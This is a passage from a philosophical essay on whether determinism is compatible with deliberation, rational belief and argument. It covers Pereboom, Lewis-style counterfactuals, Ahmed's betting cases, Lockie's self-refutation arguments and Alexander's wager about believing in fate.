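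If repairs like these work, there is a sense in which the smoker can ask either the pharmacist or the friend. A sceptic whose whole case is that nobody ever has more than one option would then have to abandon it. Pereboom, however, argues against basic desert on the grounds that causes beyond our control produce our choices. He could accept that the smoker can ask either of them, in this sense, and still deny that she deserves blame for asking the wrong one.

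Chevarie-Cossette would resist this because he expects the "can" in free will, the power to choose, to be the same as the "can" in deliberation, the activity of choosing. Pereboom thinks that the "can" people use when they deliberate often refers to what they don't yet know, or is too vague to mean anything more specific. The dilemma depends more on what this "can" means than on the sugar balls. The dilemma does give sceptics a good reason to stop saying, without qualification, that nobody could ever have done anything else.

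Widerker's *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) raises the objection that Pereboom still can't explain how the determinist differs from someone who would be irrational to deliberate. But they do seem to differ. The locked door will stop the person in the room whichever exit they conclude is better. If the smoker doesn't ask her friend, it will be because she didn't conclude that she should.

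Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, thinks that a defence of the determinist must show that the two attitudes are consistent and that people can hold both without great psychological strain. He offers a case meant to show that they can.

### Deciding while expecting to fail

Chevarie-Cossette also has an objection about the decision at the end of deliberation. It would be odd to decide "I'll swim this afternoon, though I can't", or to tell someone "I can't help you, but I promise I will", because decisions and promises are for planning, and nobody can plan on something they think impossible. He imagines Skye, who is choosing between a run and a swim and believes she is unable to do one of them, though she doesn't know which. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. But for a moment she has decided on something that, for all she knows,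 is impossible.

Someone who thinks people can do only what they actually do may doubt for some time that she can carry out her own decision. Skye, for example, may decide to visit her mother in two weeks and suspect for a whole week that she won't go. She must then also suspect that she can't go. Someone who thinks people can do things they don't actually do could suspect that he won't go and still be confident that he can.

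This objection matters for changing habits, since smokers who decide to quit often have good reason to expect a relapse. A smoker who denies that anyone can do otherwise has to say that if she relapses, she was never able to quit this time. That sounds discouraging, but her own later choices would help make it true, and it doesn't mean that she would have relapsed however hard she tried. She can still plan, because planning requires her to think only that deciding to quit makes quitting more likely and that throwing out her ashtrays makes it more likely still. Chevarie-Cossette has shown that she must be careful with the word "can", which sounds as if it is about whether trying would work. She has to use it in another sense, and could easily confuse the two.

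### Deliberation as inquiry

Karen Nielsen avoids the dispute by treating deliberation as a kind of inquiry, an account she finds in Aristotle. You start with something you want to achieve and work back through its causes until you reach something you can do. Someone who wants to get home after the last train works out that they need cash for a taxi, that they can get cash from a machine and that there is a machine round the corner. They may never compare two options, and they may discover that there is no way home. Since this kind of deliberation ends in a belief about the best means, it seems no more problematic for a determinist than wondering whether quitting at 60 does any good.

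Chevarie-Cossette replies that an inquiry into the best means must still be limited to means that are available. If he wants to get from Europe to Australia next week, a military jet may be the fastest way, but he would be daydreaming if he seriously considered it. A deliberator therefore has to presume that the means being compared are open, which again raises the problem of how a determinist can presume this.

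Nielsen's example shows that some means don't belong on the list, but both openness and efficacy can explain why. He has no access to a jet, so he wouldn't fly one even if he decided to. He would be on a commercial flight if he decided to take it, even though he won't book it. Nielsen's account therefore doesn't settle which principle is right, but it does remove the impression that deliberating means considering several options and believing that all of them are open.

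Nielsen also discusses Aron Ralston, who cut off his own hand to free himself from a boulder. In such a case, it seems rational to decide to do something you think you can't do. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that deliberating was useful to Ralston, but distinguishes this from deliberating rationally, just as a belief can sometimes be useful even though it is false.

### What "if I chose otherwise" means

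Deliberative efficacy depends on sentences such as "if the smoker decided to ask her friend, she would ask her friend". If the past and the laws of nature have settled that she will decide to ask the pharmacist, it isn't obvious what that sentence is about. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of such conditionals, if anything in the present of a deterministic world had been different, then either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different.

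To work out what would happen if the smoker asked her friend, the philosopher David Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which she does. These worlds match ours exactly until just before the decision, depart slightly from our laws of nature, and then follow them again. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates this with Richard Nixon and the button on a washing machine. Suppose Nixon didn't press it. In the closest worlds where he did, perhaps one neuron in his brain fired that didn't fire in ours, and his clothes were ready an hour after he pressed the button. The extra firing violates our laws, but an imaginary world can have slightly different ones, so Lewis is not giving Nixon the power to break the laws of nature.

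The other possibility is that the laws would have been the same and the past different. If the neuron had fired, the brain would have been in a slightly different state a second earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the universe. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Cian Dorr has made a strong case for this view. The differences in the distant past could be microscopic and of no interest to anyone, so the view is less extravagant than it sounds.

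A third approach treats the choice as an intervention, like the coin toss that decides which patients see the doctor. We imagine the smoker's decision changed, leave everything it doesn't affect as it was, and follow the consequences. This is how people usually think about their options, and it ignores how the decision came to be different. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) defends a theory with a similar result, in which, if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws and the universe would have started in the same state. The disadvantage is that no complete history of the world fits this description, since the same starting state and the same deterministic laws always lead to the same choice.

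These three accounts almost always agree in practice. If the smoker had asked her friend, the friend would have recommended tablets, whether we imagine that a neuron fired differently, that the big bang was slightly different, or just that she chose differently.

### A chess program

Chess programs compare moves they will never make. Suppose a program is considering three moves. It copies the position, tries each move on the copy, works out the opponent's best reply and scores the result. Taking a pawn with the queen scores −8, because a bishop is guarding the pawn and the opponent would win a queen worth 9 for a pawn worth 1. Moving a knight scores 0 and castling scores 0.5, so the program castles.

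If the program is deterministic, it will castle every time it gets this position with the same settings, so it was never going to take the pawn. But it castled because castling scored higher. If the bishop had been elsewhere, taking the pawn would have scored 1 and the program would have taken it. Comparing the moves therefore mattered, even though only one of them was going to happen.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes the same situation in general terms. If a good decision procedure *f* gives the answer *b* in a situation *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *b*, and no other answer is possible. But to reach that answer, the procedure has to work out what would follow if *f*(*x*) were another answer, *c*. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, define an agent as something that, like the chess program,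 models the world, uses the model to assess the consequences of different actions, and reliably performs the best one. They assume a deterministic universe for simplicity, and their definition doesn't presuppose any theory of free will.

The program also excludes illegal moves before it starts scoring, but it does score legal moves that it won't make. Its list follows deliberative efficacy, since the program would play any move on the list that scored highest. Adding the sentence "this program is deterministic" to its data wouldn't change any of the scores.

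A chess program shows that comparing options is useful even when only one of them is going to happen. It can't show what people take for granted when they deliberate, because it may not presume anything. But a person could compare moves in the same way, and it is hard to see where they would have to assume something that a determinist denies. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2024) takes a related view of time, tracing the openness of the future to the perspective of the agent who is deliberating.

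A person may be able to deliberate even when they already know what they will do. Chevarie-Cossette describes a chess beginner whose teacher has told him to castle. The beginner knows that he will castle, but he wants to see why it is a good move before he decides. If that counts as deliberating, epistemic openness is too strict a requirement as well.

### Betting on the distant past

Decision theorists have made the question of how a determined person should choose much more precise. Under causal decision theory, people should judge an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever they can't affect. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had done. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already decided what to put in a closed box based on whether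 it expected the person to take an extra $1,000 as well. Under causal decision theory the person should take the $1,000, and under evidential decision theory they should leave it.

In Ahmed's example, Billy offers Suzie, who believes in determinism, a choice of two bets on a statement P. P is the statement that on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, the world was in a state that, given the laws of nature, leads Suzie to take Bet 2 today.

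| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, so under causal decision theory she should treat it as fixed. If *q* is her confidence that P is true, then the expected value in dollars is 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1 for Bet 1 and *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10 for Bet 2. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever *q* is.

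But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past didn't lead her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses. Causal decision theory advises her to take a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Ahmed reports that everyone he has tried the case on, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2.

An obvious response is to leave out two of the four entries in the table because they are impossible, which is also the right answer to Brennan's defender about the patient and the doctor. Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist who follows Lewis can't say this. On Lewis's view, if P is true and Suzie were to take Bet 1, the distant past would be the same, a small miracle would occur in her brain and she would win $10, so the theorist has to count that outcome. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts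 to betting that the laws of nature will fail.

Dorr's view leads to better advice. Suzie should take Bet 2, because if she took Bet 1, the past would have been different and P would be false. Ahmed objects that this relies on a kind of dependence that isn't causal. In another post, *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to causal decision theory's requirement that we hold fixed everything we can't affect. We can't affect the past or the laws, but if we hold both fixed, determinism means our choice is fixed too.

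Suzie could also assume, while she is deciding, that nothing has determined her choice. But then P must be false, and she should take Bet 1 to lose $1 instead of $10. That doesn't help her, and it requires her to ignore her belief in determinism.

It seems better to judge each bet only against pasts that would allow Suzie to take it. Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes something similar, that we should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts our decision doesn't affect. Taking Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Taking Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1. Suzie therefore takes Bet 2 and wins.

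This kind of rule can cause trouble in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. Suppose a determinist counts the entire past and all the laws among the facts that her decision doesn't affect. The only pasts that allow her to take just the closed box are those that lead her to do so, and in 99% of them the predictor has filled it. Taking only that box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In the pasts that lead her to take the extra $1,000 too, the box is full only 1% of the time, so taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this rule, she should leave the $1,000, which is the result causal decision theorists wanted to avoid. Toby Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, raises doubts of this general kind about a proposal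 by Sandgren and Williamson. He thinks it escapes Ahmed's counterexamples, but questions whether it can always recommend taking both boxes.

Causal decision theorists can't avoid this problem by denying determinism either. Ahmed describes a version in which the laws make Suzie's choice only probable. Suppose a statement Q about the distant past is true of 20% of the people who take Bet 1 and 80% of those who take Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. Bet 1 is still better whether Q is true or false. But people who take it lose 20 cents on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3).

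This is a problem for a theory of how to choose, but Ahmed doesn't think it makes choosing pointless for Suzie. His argument assumes she can choose well or badly, since he says she should take Bet 2. Her situation is also very unusual, because her winnings depend directly on the state of the world millions of years ago. When the smoker chooses between patches and tablets, the distant past matters to her only through ordinary things like her health and habits. The treatment that would have worked for her is the same whether we imagine a small miracle or a slightly different big bang, so she has the same reason to ask the pharmacist about it.

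## Whether determinists contradict themselves by arguing

Suppose the smoker gives her brother reasons to believe that determinism is true and expects him to think about them. According to an old objection, she refutes herself by doing so. Arguing with people makes sense only if they can respond to reasons, and on her view everything her brother will ever think follows from the state of the world before he was born.

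The objection goes back to Epicurus. Lockie's *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?* quotes his remark, from the *Vatican Sayings*, that someone who claims everything happens by necessity can hardly find fault with someone who denies it, because the denial happens by necessity too. Epicurus gave a fuller version in book 25 of *On Nature*, where he says that the believer in necessity, by debating at all, treats himself as responsible for the quality of his own reasoning and his opponent as responsible for getting things wrong.

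The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the obvious reply that a believer in necessity can say both sides of the debate are necessitated and still try to show that his own position has better support. Epicurus answers that this is merely "changing a name". He thinks we get our idea of what depends on us from watching ourselves do things like talking a friend out of giving in to a bully, or going through painful dental work to avoid worse pain later. An opponent who accepts that we do these things, and just calls them necessary, hasn't shown that we are wrong about anything.

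This argument works against someone who says that reasons never change minds, because that person can't consistently try to change a mind by giving reasons. But the smoker agrees that she can persuade her brother, though she can't talk a broken leg into healing. She adds that the causes of both the conversation and its result go back to before either of them was born. This claim does more than give persuasion a new name. The Epicureans thought it was false, which is why they needed atoms that swerve.

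Even if the objection succeeds, it shows at most that determinists aren't justified in believing determinism, not that determinism is false. In a 2019 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy on Lockie's book *Free Will and Epistemology*, Chevarie-Cossette describes a student called Tommy who believes that he has no beliefs. Holding this belief makes it false. Suppose instead that Tommy believes he won't form a single justified belief all day. This could be true, but if it is, he isn't justified in believing it. Determinism is at most like this second belief, because the smoker's arguing for it doesn't make it false. Kearns makes the same point about Lockie's arguments in a review with the same title as the book. Even if they succeed, determinism may be true, though we couldn't be justified in believing it.

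That would still be a serious problem for the smoker, who thinks she has good reasons to offer her brother. Modern philosophers have argued for it in three ways. Some say that a determinist has no reason to try to persuade anyone, some that a belief produced by causes can't be justified, and some that nobody can judge what they ought to believe unless they could have believed something else.

### Whether a determinist has a reason to argue

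One of Lockie's arguments covers all deliberate activity, including debate. As Kearns summarises it, everything we do deliberately is an attempt to change or avoid something, but if determinism is true, we can't change or avoid anything. Since it is futile to try to change what we know we can't, it would then be futile even to try to understand determinism.

Kearns replies that we are powerless only in a sense that doesn't make trying futile. The smoker can't make a timeless truth about her brother's future beliefs false, but she can still affect what he comes to believe. Lockie's argument is a form of the lazy argument, which he openly defends in his book.

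According to Kearns, Lockie's defence of the lazy argument seems to become the stronger claim that a deterministic world would contain no agents. Kearns asks why determinism would rule them out. A deterministic universe could contain creatures almost exactly like people, which read books, argued and behaved just as we do. If we met them, Lockie would have to say that they didn't really think or act. Kearns asks whether we could then treat them however we pleased, and it is hard to believe that we could.

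Epicurus's saying is appealing partly because "finding fault" covers both correcting people and blaming them. The smoker can correct her brother for confusing determinism with fatalism without claiming that he deserves blame for it.

### Whether a caused belief can be justified

Karl Popper thought that if physical determinism is true, it "is not arguable". He reasoned that if purely physical conditions explain all our beliefs, we deceive ourselves when we think that the force of an argument persuaded us. Lockie argues similarly that a justified belief must come at least partly from something that justifies it, such as evidence. But if determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determine what we believe, and there was no evidence for anything at the Big Bang.

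Kearns points out that "entirely determine" can mean either that the Big Bang and the laws were enough to ensure the belief or that nothing else helped to produce it. Determinism implies only the first. Later events can also be causes of the belief, just as the fifth domino is a cause of the last one's fall, and one of those events may be the smoker reading a good argument.

A commenter on Lockie's post illustrated the point with a calculator. Its construction determines that it shows 4 for 2 + 2, which is why people can rely on it. A badly programmed calculator is just as determined and gives wrong answers. Chance wouldn't improve either of them, and the good calculator would be less reliable if it occasionally displayed a random number.

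The important difference is between a belief that responds to the evidence and one that would have arisen whatever the evidence was. Two thermometers in a room at 20 degrees might both read 20, even though one has been stuck there for years. If the room had been at 15 degrees, the working thermometer would have read 15 and the stuck one would still have read 20. Their current readings are the same, so telling them apart requires changing the temperature, for example by opening a window.

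People can differ in the same way. Suppose the smoker believes in determinism because she has studied the arguments, while a friend believes in it because a hypnotist told him to. Both beliefs have causes and may be true. If the arguments had been bad, she would have noticed and rejected them, but the friend would believe in determinism anyway. In the notation used earlier, the output of her *f* depends on the evidence, while his *f* is constant. Her brother can test this by slipping a bad argument for determinism into conversation and seeing whether she objects. To describe this difference, we have to make sense of what she would have believed in other circumstances, which a determinist can do in any of the ways described for choices. Her belief doesn't have to be undetermined.

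Popper's argument does succeed against the stronger claim that natural events, rather than reasons, produce our actions. Chevarie-Cossette argues that some people might deny free will on these grounds. If the claim is true of actions, it is equally true of beliefs, and then nobody believes in free-will scepticism for a reason. He rightly concludes that sceptics shouldn't rely on it. The problem is that the claim treats natural events and reasons as alternatives. Determinists can hold that natural events produce our beliefs and that some of those events consist in our grasping reasons. Whether grasping a reason can be a natural event is part of the dispute about mind and body, which doesn't depend on determinism.

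Sceptics might seem to face another problem. Many say that we aren't responsible for our actions because we aren't responsible for what caused them, and so on back to our birth. If the same is true of beliefs, it may look as if none of them are really ours, and so none are rational. Chevarie-Cossette replies that responsibility and justification have different structures. A detective who concludes that the killer is a woman because there is an earring in the room must know about the earring, but he doesn't have to be responsible for knowing about it. He may have seen it just because he was facing that way, and his conclusion is just as reasonable.

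But a thermometer can be reliable without knowing what temperature is or being able to ask whether it is faulty or explain its reading. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, such as perception and memory, which simply comes to us, from reflective knowledge, which we get by thinking, interpreting and assessing. Nascimento (2024) uses this distinction in *Um argumento epistêmico transcendental em favor do Livre-Arbítrio*. He accepts that some kinds of rationality don't require free will, but argues that reflective knowledge, including philosophical knowledge, does.

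Someone who argues for determinism does need abilities that a thermometer lacks. The smoker has to understand her reasons, notice when two of them conflict and go back over steps that her brother questions. But these abilities also consist in responding to things in the right way. When she rechecks a step, she should find a mistake if and only if there is one. It helps her if the result depends on whether the step is sound, and an undetermined result would be no better. If determinism is true, she may not be responsible for how carefully she checks, and Lockie thinks she needs that responsibility.

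### The risk of false beliefs

*Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism* (2025) argues that determinism would make our beliefs too risky to count as knowledge, even if they happen to be true. It starts from the physicist Nicolas Gisin's remark that without free will we could never decide to test a theory. Perhaps objects tend to fly upwards, and our programming makes us look only when one is falling. Our belief that things fall would then be an extreme case of a belief that doesn't track the evidence.

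The argument has five axioms, and a computer has checked that they imply that determinism is false. Roughly, if determinism is true, two possible universes with the same laws can differ only if they began differently. The argument treats the beginning as a single fact, so a universe that began differently counts as very close to ours, however differently it turned out. For many of our beliefs, in a large share of possible universes the same person forms the same belief in the same way and is wrong. If all these universes are close to ours, the beliefs are too risky to be knowledge. But some of these beliefs are knowledge, so determinism is false.

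The derivation is valid, so its conclusion holds if the axioms are true. The doubtful axiom is that such universes are close. *Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism* defends it by comparing two balls. One falls if a coin lands heads, and the other falls if the universe began with one physical law rather than another. The risk of falling seems the same in both cases, although a different law would change far more than a different toss.

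That may be right about balls, but it isn't a good test of knowledge. We can learn how warm this room is from a working thermometer, even if a universe with a different beginning could have contained the same thermometer showing the same figure in a colder room. We judge a thermometer by how it behaves in conditions like the ones we use it in. Gisin's observers have poor evidence because they look only when things are falling, and their evidence would be just as poor if they did so by chance or by free choice. They could leave a camera running to find out what happens when they aren't looking.

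### Lockie's argument from duty

Lockie's best-known argument concerns rationality, not reliability. He thinks that being justified, in one important sense, means having reasoned as one ought. He describes a lazy detective who fails to seal the crime scene in time, contaminates the DNA evidence, barely reads the witness statements, and ends up sincerely believing that a certain suspect did it. Lockie accepts that by then the detective can't help believing this. The detective is still unjustified because he neglected his duties as an investigator, and this would be so even if the suspect turned out to be guilty.

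Zanetti, another contributor to the special issue, sets out the argument in steps. Slightly simplified, they are as follows.

1. If determinism is true, nobody can reason otherwise than they do.
2. People are unjustified, in the sense of having neglected an intellectual duty, only if they could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is ever unjustified in this sense.
4. If nobody is ever unjustified in this sense, nobody is ever justified in it either.
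5. So if determinism is true, nobody who believes in it is justified in this sense.

Compatibilists who think that people can often do otherwise in a deterministic world will reject premise 1. For everyone else, the argument depends mostly on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which supports premise 2. If the detective had been locked in a cellar and unable to seal the crime scene, we wouldn't say that he had neglected his duty.

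Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu accept premise 1 and the principle for the sake of argument. If the smoker can't reject determinism, and "ought" implies "can", then it is false that she ought to reject it. But that doesn't trouble her, because she thinks determinism is true. Lockie needs to show that she isn't justified in accepting it, but the principle doesn't show this, because she can accept determinism and already does. To reach his conclusion, he needs a second principle, that people ought to do something only if they are able not to do it.

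Elzein and Pernu reject the principle that we ought to do or believe something only if we could do otherwise. Most people couldn't hold their hand in a flame for five minutes, yet they still ought not to. Most people can't doubt that 1 + 1 = 2, but that doesn't weaken their reasons for believing it. "Ought" implies "can" is attractive because it seems unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it isn't unreasonable to demand what someone will do anyway. So justification may require the ability to believe what the evidence supports, without requiring the ability to believe something else.

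They also reject the suggestion that people have duties only when they are responsible for what they do. A five-year-old may be too young to deserve blame for playing with live cables, but when her parents tell her that she ought not to touch them, what they say is true, because she would get a shock. Similarly, her reason to believe that 5 × 5 = 25 comes from arithmetic and doesn't depend on whether anyone could blame her for getting it wrong.

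Lockie defends premise 4 by arguing that if nothing could count as irrational, we couldn't use the word "rational" either, just as someone who couldn't make sense of anything not being red couldn't use the word "red". Elzein and Pernu reply that we can understand a word that applies to nothing. For example, no existing thing fails to exist, but we know what non-existence is. Similarly, a determinist can understand what it would be to neglect an intellectual duty by imagining a world where people could have done otherwise. In practice she needs to tell strong evidence from weak, and she may be able to do that even if she never believes anything on weak evidence.

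This saves the smoker's own belief, but not everything she might want to say about her brother's. Suppose he has refused to look at the best arguments for determinism. If he couldn't have done otherwise, and "ought" implies "can" in that strict sense, then it is false that he ought to have looked at them. Epicurus's saying then has some force, because she can't accuse her brother of failing to reason as he ought.

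Chevarie-Cossette goes further and argues that if people can never do otherwise, they never have an obligation to believe anything except what they already believe, and an obligation that nobody can break is hardly an obligation. Without obligations nobody is irrational, and if nobody can be irrational, it makes little sense to call anyone rational. He concludes that a free-will sceptic must either accept that people may be able to do otherwise or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". He thinks both options are a problem for sceptics, because many of them use the principle in their own arguments.

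We seem to lose little by giving up "ought implies can" for beliefs. Chevarie-Cossette considers the idea that rules of reasoning are like rules of etiquette or professional duties, which still apply to people who can't follow them. A dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident has an excuse, but still hasn't done what the job requires. Similarly, a man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing contradictions is still irrational. Chevarie-Cossette rejects this comparison because having true beliefs matters in itself and following etiquette doesn't. But a standard can matter and still apply to people who can't meet it. Health matters a great deal, and a paralysed leg falls short of it even though its owner can do nothing about it. In the same way, the smoker can say that her brother's reasoning falls short and leave open whether he could have done better.

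Zanetti asks instead why a determinist should mind the conclusion. The determinist can admit that she isn't justified in Lockie's sense and add that she has good evidence and that her reasoning is reliable. To prove that she contradicts herself, Lockie has to show that judging determinism to be true commits a person to the existence of intellectual duties.

Zanetti tests this by asking what the detective could sensibly deny while still judging that the suspect did it. He couldn't add that there is no evidence for this or that his investigation was careless, since he would then have to doubt his conclusion. But he could say that the evidence is good, that he was careful, and that nobody has a duty to be careful. That may be a strange view, but it doesn't undermine his conclusion. He can also aim at the truth without accepting such a duty, just as an archer can aim at the centre of a target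 without thinking that anyone is obliged to.

Lockie thinks there is a "last ought" that nobody can give up, because people who abandon every "ought" must claim that we ought to do so. In his preface to the special issue, he anticipates the reply that they could appeal to another kind of justification. He answers that they would have to show that notions like truth and reliability can fully replace "ought" without tacitly relying on it. This is a reasonable demand. Perhaps calling evidence "good" already means that people ought to be convinced by it. But an "ought" of that kind would be a standard, like health, and it isn't clear that it would imply "can", so it would be no use in premise 2.

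Nascimento illustrates the other side with an example from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford. A shipowner has serious doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them to save the cost of repairs and sincerely wishes the emigrants on board well. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Nascimento argues that if earlier causes determined all of this, the shipowner isn't responsible for his negligence, and we can't criticise him for it as an investigator. A sceptic will accept that he doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense, but his reasoning was still badly flawed. His belief came from his wish to save money, so he would have reached it whether or not the ship was sound. That criticism is true whatever caused him to reason that way.

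Zanetti adds that even if Lockie's argument worked, we would be in the uncomfortable position of having to presuppose free will whenever we made a judgement, while possibly having good evidence that it does not exist.

### "You have no choice but to blame him"

The charge of self-refutation also arises when determinists tell people how to treat each other. Uschanov (2001), in *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality*, imagines that Charles has convinced Diana of determinism. Charles then hears her telling off a neighbour's son for bouncing a basketball outside her bedroom window, and objects that she may not do that, because nobody can act freely. Diana answers that she then isn't free to choose whether to tell the boy off. Similarly, if a thief says in court that he couldn't help stealing, the judge can reply that he can't help convicting. Uschanov mentions the British judge Christmas Humphreys,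 a Buddhist, who attributed both his own career and the criminals' crimes to karma.

Uschanov, himself a determinist, concludes that determinism can't be a reason to stop holding people responsible, because people who hold others responsible can't help it either. But Diana's reply is another lazy argument. Even if earlier causes determine whether she goes on scolding the boy, she may stop because of what Charles says. Charles would do better to tell her that the boy doesn't deserve it. That claim is about the boy, so its truth doesn't depend on what Diana is able to do. Charles can't consistently blame her in the basic sense for scolding him, but he can still give her a reason to stop.

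The judge's reply is no better as a reason to convict. Until he has decided, he doesn't know whether the past has determined him to convict or to acquit, so determinism gives him no reason to prefer either verdict. He needs some other reason to convict, such as the evidence and the protection of the public.

People who reject determinism are in the same position when they argue with determinists. Suppose the smoker's brother tells a determinist, "You should stop telling people that they have no choice." His complaint about the wording is fair, since "no choice" suggests that deciding makes no difference, and determinism doesn't imply that. But he can sensibly argue with her without first settling whether she is determined, because he only needs her to understand his reason and respond to it. She needs only the same from him when she argues for determinism. And if his reason is that such talk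 makes people behave badly, he is already assuming that what people hear affects what they do.

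## The argument that doubting free will does harm

Suppose the smoker becomes a free-will sceptic as well as a determinist, and her brother tells her that doubting free will makes people behave badly. He might be trying to persuade her that scepticism is false, that she shouldn't believe it, or that she shouldn't spread it. People who worry about the effects of scepticism don't always say which of these they mean.

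### What harm can show

Even if scepticism about free will does harm, the harm is not evidence that scepticism is false. An observation counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. If a rumour that a factory will close led workers to steal tools, they would steal whether or not the rumour was true, so the thefts would not be evidence about the closure. Likewise, if people who read that free will is an illusion start cheating on their expenses, they do so because they now believe it, and they would do the same if it were false.

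The harm a belief causes can be evidence against it when the harm happens because the belief is wrong. A walker who trusts a bad map and ends up in a bog has evidence that the map is wrong. Scepticism about free will doesn't imply that effort never achieves anything. If it did, the failures of people who stopped trying would be evidence against it.

It is less clear whether the smoker should believe scepticism, because some people think that a belief's usefulness can be a reason to hold it. In a Quillette article, a writer called Edwards recommends believing in free will as a kind of Pascal's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. Here the reward is better behaviour and a better society. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who denies free will, objects on his blog Why Evolution Is True that this assumes people can force themselves to accept something they think the evidence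 is against (*Quillette advocates a new Pascal's Wager*, 2019). The smoker can't do that directly. She could read only defenders of free will for a few years, but she would have to forget why she was doing it, and the habit of avoiding unwelcome arguments might harm her more than scepticism did.

The harm done by doubting free will is most relevant to whether she should spread scepticism, since many true things would be cruel or reckless to say. The Grey Matter's *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* likewise separates whether free will exists from what happens if people believe in it.

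### Alexander's wager

Alexander of Aphrodisias made an argument of this kind in *On Fate*, which he dedicated to the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla. In chapter 21 he supposes that we can't tell whether fate settles everything, and asks whether it would be safer to wrongly believe that it does or to wrongly believe that it doesn't.

| | Fate settles everything | Some things depend on us |
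|---|---|---|
| We believe in fate | We are right | We are wrong, and we become lazy |
| We believe that some things depend on us | We are wrong, but only in words | We are right |

Alexander argues that people who wrongly believe they control some of their actions can't go wrong in what they do, because they never controlled any of it. People who wrongly believe in fate, however, will neglect things they ought to have thought about and worked at. He concludes that philosophers should "choose the less dangerous road" and lead others along it. This conclusion is about what to believe and teach, and it doesn't depend on fate being false. Hildebrandt thinks this makes the argument more successful than Alexander's others.

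The weakest part of Alexander's argument is the claim that believers in freedom are wrong "only in words". Suppose a juror thinks that a thief deserves to suffer, and so recommends ten years in prison when three would be enough to protect the public. If fate settles everything and nobody deserves to suffer, her mistake keeps the thief in prison for seven extra years. Alexander could say that fate had settled her recommendation too, but the thief still spends those years in prison, and he wouldn't have if she had believed something else. A compatibilist could deny that she was mistaken, because people can deserve punishment even if determinism is true, but Alexander can't, because he thinks that fate would leave nobody responsible for anything.

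Whether believing in fate makes people lazy is a question of psychology. Alexander's only reason for thinking it does is that believers will expect whatever must happen to happen without them, which is the lazy argument. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would reason like this once they had heard Chrysippus's reply, but she thinks they might have other reasons to be lazy. They might decide that they aren't the ultimate source of their actions and so can't be to blame for staying on the sofa, or they might be persuaded by Brennan's objection that nobody knows which efforts are necessary. She points out that Alexander doesn't need these reasons to be correct. He needs only that ordinary people, who can't settle a dispute that still divides philosophers, could reasonably find them convincing.

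However, having an excuse not to act doesn't give someone a motive not to act. Someone who sees a child fall into a pond and thinks "nobody could blame me for staying here" has no reason to stay unless they would rather be comfortable than save the child, and most people wouldn't. The excuse is more dangerous when people are already tempted not to act, as they are with exercise, tax returns and visits to relatives.

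Hildebrandt also examines a case that Alexander passes over, where people believe in fate and are right. If the belief makes them lazy, the child still drowns. Their laziness was predetermined, but it would still have been better if they hadn't held the belief. She takes this as another reason not to promote determinism. It also changes the argument, because if laziness does the same harm whether or not determinism is true, the likelihood of determinism no longer matters. The question is just whether believing in it does more harm than good.

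Hildebrandt notes that Alexander offers only half a Pascal's Wager, because he weighs the risks of each belief and ignores the advantages. The Stoics could say that people who accept fate become happier by learning to want only what happens. Alexander could reply that a sense of freedom makes people happy too. Hildebrandt doesn't think adding the advantages favours either side.

Whether accepting determinism does more harm than good depends on how many people it harms or helps, and by how much, and neither side has those numbers. Suppose that one in twenty people who accept determinism becomes lazy and loses 20 points of well-being, while the rest gain 2 by being less angry with other people. The average result is a gain of 0.9 (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20). If one in five becomes lazy, it is a loss of 2.4 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20). We can't work out from the logic of the wager which of these is closer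 to the truth.

### Smilansky's illusion

Saul Smilansky, the best-known modern defender of keeping quiet, agrees with the sceptics more than Alexander would. He thinks that libertarian free will doesn't exist, but that compatibilists are partly right. It matters morally whether the colleague took someone's lunch on purpose or by mistake, and we should go on treating the two differently. But Smilansky considers such distinctions superficial, because the colleague was never ultimately in control of becoming someone who steals lunches. He thinks this makes blaming the colleague unfair in a way that compatibilism can't remove.

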